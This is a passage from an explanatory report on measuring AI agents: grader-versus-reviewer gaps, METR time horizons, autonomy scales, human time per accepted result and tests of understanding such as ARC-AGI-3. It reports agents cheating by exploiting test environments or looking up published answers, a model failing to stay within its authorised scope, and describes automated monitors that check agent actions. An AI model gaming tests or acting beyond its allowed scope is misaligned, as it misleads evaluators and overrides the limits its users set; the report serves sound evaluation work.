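After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores for the agents averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their objections included poor style, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the reported fault.

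The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the adjustment assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject good work by an agent as good work by a person. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. None of this seems enough to remove a gap of 24 points, which appeared in all three projects.

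There is much less evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic grader's, but when METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Human reviewers also noticed progress that tests would miss. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

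METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better anyway. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means 60% of the repairs are ready to use.

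### How the agent obtained its successes

A correct result is not enough if the agent got it in a way the task did not allow. The record of a run often shows this when the score doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' records, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent had looked up the published answer. They also found that one of τ-bench's official agents had examples from the benchmark in its instructions, so they removed that agent's results.

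Checking the records can also justify raising a score. On three benchmarks, agents encountered obstacles in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of their failed tasks. Not all of these obstacles caused the failure, but an assessor who looks only for cheating would miss them.

The treatment of cheating had an extraordinary effect on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. It detected this more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depends on what happens to those attempts:

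| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would have made Sol look far ahead of both. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

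The standard rule is the most useful of the three for someone who wants work done without cheating. It may underestimate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. It also counts any cheating that METR missed as success. METR has been improving its automatic monitors for this reason, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Leaving out the cheating attempts biases the result if models cheat mainly on tasks they would otherwise fail, because the remaining tasks are then too easy and the horizon comes out too long. In Sol's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. An assessor would probably learn more from new runs with clearer instructions than from any way of handling the old ones, because METR believes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

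An agent's *authorised scope* is the set of systems, data and actions that the person in charge has allowed it to use. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, a model can be too unreliable at staying within its scope to release, no matter how many tasks it completes.

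One could argue that such results should still count, because the agent produced what the user asked for and showed a real ability. Rules can also be badly written, as the airline's policy perhaps was in Anthropic's flight-booking example. Failing the agent automatically would treat a sensible reading of an unclear rule the same as a deliberate breach of a clear one.

The limits a user sets on an agent are part of the task. If a firm forbids an agent to touch its customer database, and the agent finishes a half-day job by changing that database, the firm has not received the work it asked for. Counting the result as a success would also reward developers for training agents to ignore limits. Results obtained by breaking the limits should therefore count as failures when the claim is about dependable use or the replacement of labour. They are still important evidence of what the agent can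 do, so an assessor who deletes them when judging hazard could seriously underestimate the danger.

Testers can record separately whether the agent got the result and whether it stayed within scope. They need to write the limits into the task before the run. If a limit turns out to be unclear, they should rewrite the task and run it again, because deciding what the limit meant after seeing the result can easily favour the agent they hoped would win.

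If one in five of the example agent's recorded successes is unacceptable at every task length, because the work is poor or the agent exceeded its scope, its 50% horizon falls by almost half. Its acceptance rate on four-hour tasks is then 80% of 50%, or 40%. To have half of its results accepted, it needs a recorded success rate of 62.5%, which it reaches on tasks of about 2 hours and 13 minutes, given the slope of 0.6 used earlier.

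The agent no longer has an 80% horizon, which was previously 48 minutes, because its acceptance rate stays just below 80% even on the shortest tasks, where it nearly always records a success. If half of its recorded successes were unacceptable, as METR found for changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, it would have no 50% horizon either.

The cost per success also changes. At $40 per attempt, 100 four-hour tasks cost $4,000, which is $80 for each of the 50 recorded successes but $100 for each of the 40 accepted results. The $100 covers only the agent's attempts, not the work of finding out which 40 results are acceptable.

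## Measuring how much human involvement remains

Finding those 40 results, writing the instructions and redoing the rejected tasks all take human work. People often call an agent more autonomous when it needs less of this work, but they also use the word for things that can change without the agent getting any better.

### Capability, design and use

"Autonomy" can refer to what an agent can do alone, what its design lets it do without asking, or what its users let it do in practice. The example agent can finish half of its four-hour tasks alone. Its developer may still have built it to ask for approval before every command, and a user may have turned those requests off. A single setting can change what the agent may do without asking, but making it more capable takes a better model or harness.

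*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "autonomy" only to describe an agent's design. By its definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word for how independently agents work in use, which depends on the model, the user and the product. Both usages are reasonable, but neither kind of autonomy is a measure of capability.

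### The five user roles

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
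|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves the planning to the user | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission for an important action | Approve, reject or supply a password |
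| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

To show that this is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. The user asks about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 3 the agent drafts a research plan, and the user might tell it to leave out the data analysis for now. At level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts.

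The level name "consultant" can mean nearly opposite things, so a claim about levels has to name the scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant and the agent leads. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the *AI* is the consultant, at level 2, and acts only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test they call an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it reaches the required rate.

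The result depends heavily on the required success rate. On four-hour tasks, the example agent is at level 5 if half of its attempts have to succeed, but at a lower level if four in five do. The test measures the least help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice. A developer could build an agent that passes without help and still make it ask permission for everything. It is better to report the help an agent needs separately from the permissions it has.

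### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Another approach is to rate the work instead of the agent. In a first attempt, Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks in AI research and development (R&D) and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much its researchers thought current AI automated it. Anthropic adopted Epoch's scale for its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

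Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels. AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement, from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

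凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got these figures. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

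So Claude rated its own contribution. The 26% isn't necessarily too high, but outsiders should want people to check it. Work records may also not show how much supervision a task needed, since an engineer who spends an hour correcting an agent might write only that the job is done. Anthropic could take a random sample of the tasks and ask the people who did them to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings, and to say how long they spent.

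The index counts work in which Claude does "most" of a task under supervision, rather than "large portions" of it under close direction. If Claude was just below that threshold on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have produced the rise from under 1% to 26%. At least 64% of the work is still at AL3, so the index could rise much further in the same way. This doesn't rule out a real increase, but the index does not measure human hours, and 26% does not mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer of them.

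Even at AL4, a person still supervises. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which by its definition also works under human direction.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and says the numbers would change if AI companies coordinated to slow down. It plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them.

In November 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that researchers used Claude mainly to assist with their work rather than replace it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on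 its own. That conclusion is compatible with the index if Claude mostly leads the less important tasks. Readers cannot check it in detail, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish promised a further report with the company's own analysis.

### What usage records can show

Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice used usage records instead of ratings on a scale. It covered sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it cannot reliably group its customers' requests into sessions.

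The most quoted result is about the length of uninterrupted runs, which Anthropic measures from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest runs have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because Claude Code's user base doubled or because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

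The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause and that users were also learning to trust the agent with more, which seems plausible. Anthropic also compares these runs, which lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with the nearly five-hour time horizon METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, and suggests that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle.

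The comparison is weak evidence for this, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's hours are the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's minutes are the time the agent runs. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour. METR's figure is also based on a 50% success rate, which few users would accept.

Counting interventions avoids the problem of speed. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. These results are encouraging, though Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. A count also gives every intervention equal weight. If each took two minutes in August and five in December (invented figures), human time would have risen from about 11 minutes per session to more than 16.

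The *auto-approval rate* is the share of sessions in which the user lets the agent act without asking first. Among Claude Code users, it was about 20% for new users and over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Either figure alone would misrepresent how closely experienced users supervise.

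The reasons for a stop also matter, because an agent that stops more often isn't necessarily worse. Claude sorted samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed runs by cause. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, which can be the right thing to do.

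Among agents run by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones did. Overall, 73% of actions seemed to involve a person. This figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It could also miss people who review an agent's work later, because Anthropic cannot see what happens outside its own systems. The data cover only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the sessions were overwhelmingly about programming.

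Waiting complicates any measure based on time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic report in which agents inside the company spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A ten-hour session might therefore contain only two hours of work by the agent. As agents did more work, the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

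### Human minutes per accepted result

For an employer, the most useful quantity is the human time needed to get one acceptable result. Let $t$ be the time an employee needs to do the task by hand, $s$ the time to specify it for the agent, $r$ the time to review the result, and $a$ the share of results that the reviewer accepts. If the employee redoes every rejected task from scratch, the expected human time is

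$$H = s + r + (1-a)\,t$$

and the gain is $t/H$. The example agent's acceptance rates, after removing poor work and results obtained out of scope, are 40% on four-hour tasks and 64% on 48-minute ones. The other times here are invented:

| Task | Specify | Review | Redo by hand | Expected total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 15 min | 30 min | 60% of 240 min = 144 min | 189 min | 1.27 times |
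| 48 minutes | 5 min | 10 min | 36% of 48 min = 17 min | 32 min | 1.49 times |

An agent with a four-hour time horizon therefore makes this employee only 1.27 times as productive on four-hour tasks. The employee spends more than three-quarters of the remaining time redoing failures. The gain is currently larger on the 48-minute tasks, but a more reliable agent would reverse this. With 80% acceptance on both, the employee would be 2.58 times as productive on four-hour tasks and 1.95 times as productive on 48-minute ones, because specifying and reviewing take up a larger part of a short task.

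Setting $H$ equal to $t$ gives the acceptance rate at which the agent saves no time, $(s+r)/t$. This rate is 19% for the four-hour tasks and 31% for the short ones. The agent's price raises the acceptance rate needed to break even. At $40 per attempt, saving 51 minutes on a four-hour task is worth the money only if the employee's time costs more than about $47 an hour.

Redoing everything from scratch is a pessimistic assumption. If the employee can use enough of each rejected result to halve the work, human time falls to 117 minutes and the gain rises to 2.05 times. If the firm instead drops the rejected tasks, it spends 112.5 human minutes on specification and review for each accepted result but leaves 60% of its tasks undone.

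The calculation also assumes that review catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one failure in ten, or skims each result for five minutes and misses half of them. The last column adds ten hours of later repair work for each missed failure:

| Review of four-hour tasks (invented) | Recorded human time | Apparent gain | Bad results among those accepted | Gain after repairs |
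|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, misses none | 189 min | 1.27 times | 0% | 1.27 times |
| 30 minutes, misses one in ten | 175 min | 1.37 times | 13% | 1.14 times |
| 5 minutes, misses half | 92 min | 2.61 times | 43% | 0.88 times |

The careless reviewer looks twice as productive as the careful one because each missed failure appears to save four hours of rework. Once the time spent on repairs is counted, the firm would have been better off without the agent. Skimming is worthwhile only if a missed failure takes less than about five hours and 20 minutes to fix. Anyone measuring human time therefore has to track accepted results for some time or have a second person check a sample.

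Reviewing can also limit how much an organisation gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. An employee who spends 30 minutes on each review can check at most 16 results in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running.

Asking staff how much time they save is a poor substitute for timing them. In its review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Diario Popular reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model sped up their work by as much as 12 times. METR's central estimate was that development at the company had become about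 twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, since faster individual work need not speed up development equally, but the gap between them is large enough to be a good reason for timing the work directly.

### When less supervision is not progress

Human involvement may fall because the tasks have become easier, even if the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a firm's hard tasks need five interventions each and its easy ones need one. If the share of easy tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the average falls from 4.2 interventions to 2.6 with the same agent. A similar shift could explain part of the fall among Anthropic's staff. Comparing tasks of the same kind and difficulty would remove this effect.

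Users may also have stopped paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where people approve actions without properly considering them. In the first section's example, an employee spent two minutes on each of an agent's 60 commands. Another employee might spend two seconds on each and leave the same record of 60 approvals. A firm can test for this by planting a few known faults among the agent's actions and counting how many the employee notices. If supervision time and the detection rate both fall, the employee has probably become careless, but if the detection rate stays steady while supervision time falls, the employee's trust in the agent is easier to justify.

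Software may have taken over some of the supervision. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks each agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. A count of human minutes would leave out almost all of this supervision. Whether the supervision is enough depends on what the monitors miss, and the number of blocked actions does not measure that.

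Some human involvement is worth keeping even when the agent does not need it. Someone learning a language gains little if an agent does all the translations, and a user may have to remain legally responsible for a decision. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend lower levels of autonomy for some work, however capable the agent is. Similarly, a bank that requires two people to approve a large payment would not usually consider it technical progress to remove one of them.

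Anthropic opposes rules that would require human approval of every action an agent takes, because it thinks they would cause delay without necessarily making agents safer. It argues that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Its usage data support part of this, since experienced users require approval for fewer actions but interrupt more often. But the data do not show that these users interrupt at the right moments, and programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the code before releasing it. In medicine or law, a mistake may be much harder to notice in time.

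A measure of human involvement is more useful if it splits people's time by purpose. Time spent because the agent lacked information, got stuck or produced bad work should fall as agents improve. Time that people deliberately spend on learning, accountability or safety should be reported separately, so that a developer cannot claim progress just by turning off approval requests.

### Measuring the human and the agent together

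Human help can affect whether the work succeeds as well as how long it takes, and testing the agent alone and then adding an estimate of human time leaves out the first effect. If a five-minute hint halfway through raised the example agent's acceptance rate on four-hour tasks from 40% to 60%, expected human time would fall from 189 minutes to 146, and the gain would rise from 1.27 times to 1.64. An evaluation that forbids help would not measure this improvement. Neither would one that only counts interventions, because it would record the hint as a failure of autonomy.

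Supervision can also take more time than it saves. The firm that approves all 60 commands spends two hours on approvals. With 15 minutes for specification and the same 60% chance of a redo, it spends an average of 279 human minutes on a task that takes 240 by hand. The approvals save time only if they raise the acceptance rate above about 56%, and the firm has to test the employee and the agent together to find out whether they do.

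A good test would randomly assign similar tasks to an employee alone, to the agent alone and to the two together. It would record the minutes spent on each kind of human work, including later repairs. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing who produced them. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation does part of this by letting the agent ask for help and recording the help it gets. It assigns an autonomy level rather than measuring the minutes of human work, which a firm would want to know, but the same records could provide both.

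The main argument against such tests is that the result depends on the people. A skilled engineer may rescue an agent that a beginner could not, and a team may get faster just by learning to write better instructions. A developer could easily present that speedup as an improvement in its agent. Tests of the agent alone are also cheaper and easier to repeat. Feng and colleagues suggest that another AI agent could simulate the user. This would make assisted tests cheaper, but a simulated user may not get tired, distracted or overconfident as a real one does.

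These are good reasons to keep testing agents alone as well and, when the claim is about progress, to have the same people work with the old and new versions in random order. Comparing the pair with the agent alone also shows whether the human is helping. Feng and colleagues note that a user may make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. If the pair does worse than the agent alone, the firm is paying for the employee's time without gaining quality, and has to decide whether the oversight is still worth the money.

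## Measuring understanding and judgement

How much oversight an agent needs depends partly on what it will do in untested cases, but a success rate describes only the cases in the sample. Many researchers think it would help to know whether an agent understands its work. Others doubt that "understanding" adds anything to a good record of results.

### Performance with and without understanding

The case for looking only at performance is that a firm pays for working programs and correct accounts, and gains nothing from an agent that understands accounting but gets the totals wrong. Nobody can observe understanding directly, even in people. Teachers infer it from what their pupils do, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation for much the same reason.

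The opposing argument is that an agent can succeed on familiar cases by using shortcuts, which then fail on unfamiliar ones. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Claude Mythos Preview's long time horizon on software tasks does not show that it could watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly. He also thinks that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. (Someone who cares only about performance would not mind where it came from.)

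Researchers have long been divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. When Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language-technology researchers in 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 51% thought it could in principle, in some non-trivial sense.

An assessor does not have to settle this. Suppose the example agent and a rival both complete half of a firm's usual four-hour tasks. A tester then changes the file formats and data layout but not the method, and the example agent completes 45% of the altered tasks while the rival completes 20%. If 30% of next year's tasks are unfamiliar in this way, the example agent will complete 48.5% of the year's tasks and the rival 41%. Someone who thinks only performance should be measured can accept this test, since 45% and 20% are success rates too. They may still dispute whether a separate test adds anything, because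 ordinary benchmarks might already contain enough unfamiliar cases.

Anyone who wants a separate test of understanding has to say which failures it would find. An agent with a usable model of a situation should learn new situations from little experience and apply a concept as well as it explains it. It should treat the same situation the same way regardless of how it got there, and the rule it gives to explain an answer should also work on the next case. An agent that relies on shortcuts may fail at any of these while doing well on an ordinary benchmark.

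### Learning an unexplained game

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

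Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the task differs from what the system has practised. If two agents start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, the one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent by this definition than the one that needed 10,000. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs. No general procedure can calculate those lengths, so a practical test needs a substitute.

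ARC-AGI-3 measures agents by how many actions they take in an unfamiliar game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions. In one public game, ls20, the player moves a block through a maze and must discover that certain tiles change a key, which has to match a door before the player can finish the level. Later levels combine the mechanics in harder ways. ARC Prize says the games test whether an agent can explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, set goals, and plan.

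The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people without any prior knowledge solved all 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments, 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are reserved for a competition. ARC Prize runs its official tests on the semi-private games, which developers cannot train on directly.

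If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent's score is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio gives a low score to agents that try every possible move. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

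An agent's score depends on which human player is used as the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. The revised benchmark paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses an upper-median player and allows up to 115% for a level. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the upper-median player needed 14, an agent that needed 28 would score 13% against the first and 25% against the second. This change probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% in the revised paper.

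The record has since risen very quickly. These are scores on the standard harness:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the two figures for July come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% with OpenAI's preferred harness settings.

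A score of 70.3% could mean that an agent finished every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline player, or that it matched that player's efficiency but finished only part of the games. The scores at launch are easier to interpret. ARC Prize planned to stop an agent at five times the human action count, so any completed level would score at least 4%. Models scored below 1% overall, so they can have finished few levels beyond the first ones, which count least.

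Part of that early failure may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that follow the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.37% on the official games at launch, cleared every level of all five. The paper calls this a crude comparison because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature, so removing the grid may also have removed some of the reasoning. However, Opus 4.6 could evidently read a grid well enough to play when someone else had worked out the strategy. It scored 97.1% with a harness that people had built by hand for one known game, but it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

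The rise since then is strong evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar environments. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the score covers only one part of his formula, the experience gained during the game. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar games and get a better score without the model seeing any of the semi-private ones. Outsiders do not know how much of this training the leading models have had.

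Counting actions also leaves out the cost of the model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's run on the standard harness cost $24,200, or about $440 per game, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 54.9% for $5,500, or $100 per game. An assessor who cares about overall efficiency would want both the action count and the cost next to the score.

A system can also earn a low score without much of what people normally call understanding. In a 2025 preview with other games, the best system was StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network that learned by trial and error. It scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The preview's scores are not comparable with the official ones, but they show that a system can achieve some efficiency without being able to state a rule.

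### Explaining a concept and applying it

A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams depend on such links between explaining a concept and using it. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly without having the ability that the examiner infers. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a *potemkin*, after the sham villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

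In one test item, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answers that the words do not rhyme. A person might choose a bad rhyme, but would not normally do so while knowing both the rule and that the word broke it.

The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of follow-up questions a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 40% both when models had to write an example of the concept and when they had to edit one. When they had to decide whether something was an example, the reported rate was 0.55, but the researchers scaled this rate so that guessing would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got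 a little over a quarter of these questions wrong.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. In the paper's second, automatic test, models produced examples and then judged their own work. Reasoning models such as o3-mini contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o, so this kind of failure was already becoming less common. Nobody seems to have repeated the main test on the leading models of late 2026, so we can't assume the 40% figure applies to them.

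The method is still useful because it is easy to adapt. The agent that repaired pylint gave a partly correct explanation of why the word-boundary marker failed. A tester could have asked it to define a word boundary and then to say whether one exists between "S" and a colon, and between a question mark and a colon. An agent that can define the term but misjudges these cases may make a repair that works only for the reported example.

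### Recovering the structure behind the data

Agents often have to keep track of something they cannot see all at once, such as the state of a codebase after forty edits. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether success at predicting the next step shows that a model has recovered the structure that produced the data. They trained small language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always produced legal turns and usually found a valid route to the destination.

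The researchers knew the real street map, so they could test more than whether each turn was legal. If two routes lead to the same junction and the passenger wants the same destination, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If the routes lead to different junctions, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other. A typical test item gives the model two such routes and checks whether it accepts the same continuations after both. The models often failed, though they had looked almost perfect when judged one turn at a time.

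When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over others. These errors mattered when the models had to find detours. For a model trained on efficient journeys, closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random wandering coped better, presumably because it had seen more of the ways junctions connect.

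In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which they expected to be easy for a model that had learned the law. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. General-purpose models from 2025, including o3, did no better on a version of the task.

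The taxi and orbit models were small and trained for one purpose, so these results do not transfer directly to the agents of late 2026. Agents can also write their model of a situation as a program, as GPT-6 Astra did for some of ARC-AGI-3's games. A tester can check such a program for errors, such as streets that do not exist, much more easily than a neural network.

The same kind of test works on an agent without looking inside it. In a hypothetical test, a tester could give the example agent two different series of commands that both leave a folder with the same three files, then ask what the same next command would do after each series. If the answers differ, the agent has lost track of the folder in at least one case. Repeating the test after 5, 20 and 80 commands would show how long an agent can work before it starts to lose track of the codebase, which a success rate on whole tasks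 does not measure.

### Right answers for the intended reasons

An agent can also give the right answer using a rule that only happens to fit. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked o3 and other reasoning models for both the solution and the rule behind it, then classified each rule as wrong, right in the way the puzzle's designers intended, or right only by accident.

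In an invented puzzle, each example reduces several coloured shapes to one, and the intended rule is to keep the tallest. The models receive the colours as numbers. If the tallest shape in every example also happens to have the highest number, a model can follow the rule "keep the highest number" and answer correctly until a puzzle appears where the tallest shape has a low number.

With text input, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their rules still captured the intended concept, and the models failed to apply them. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overrated them on text and underrated them on images.

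Newer models solve nearly all puzzles of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. We can't tell from these scores whether the models still use accidental rules, because such rules also produced correct answers in the 2025 study. To find out, researchers would have to ask the models for their rules again.

The rule an agent states may also differ from the one it used. A safer test is a new puzzle on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. If the agent states the intended rule but gives the shortcut's answer, its explanation is no reason to trust the agent.

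A tester can misread why an agent fails a test. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", and then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 solved the puzzles once it could run code to count. GPT-4 was fragile without code, but perhaps because it struggled to count rather than to draw analogies. A tester should check the simpler skills a puzzle requires before concluding that the agent lacks the concept.

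### Judging what is worth doing

In all of these tests, somebody knows the right answer. In a *judgement task*, no one can check the result quickly or automatically, so experts have to assess it. Choosing a research question and deciding whether an argument is good are both judgement tasks. Lee points out that even after such work is finished, people may not agree on whether it was done well.

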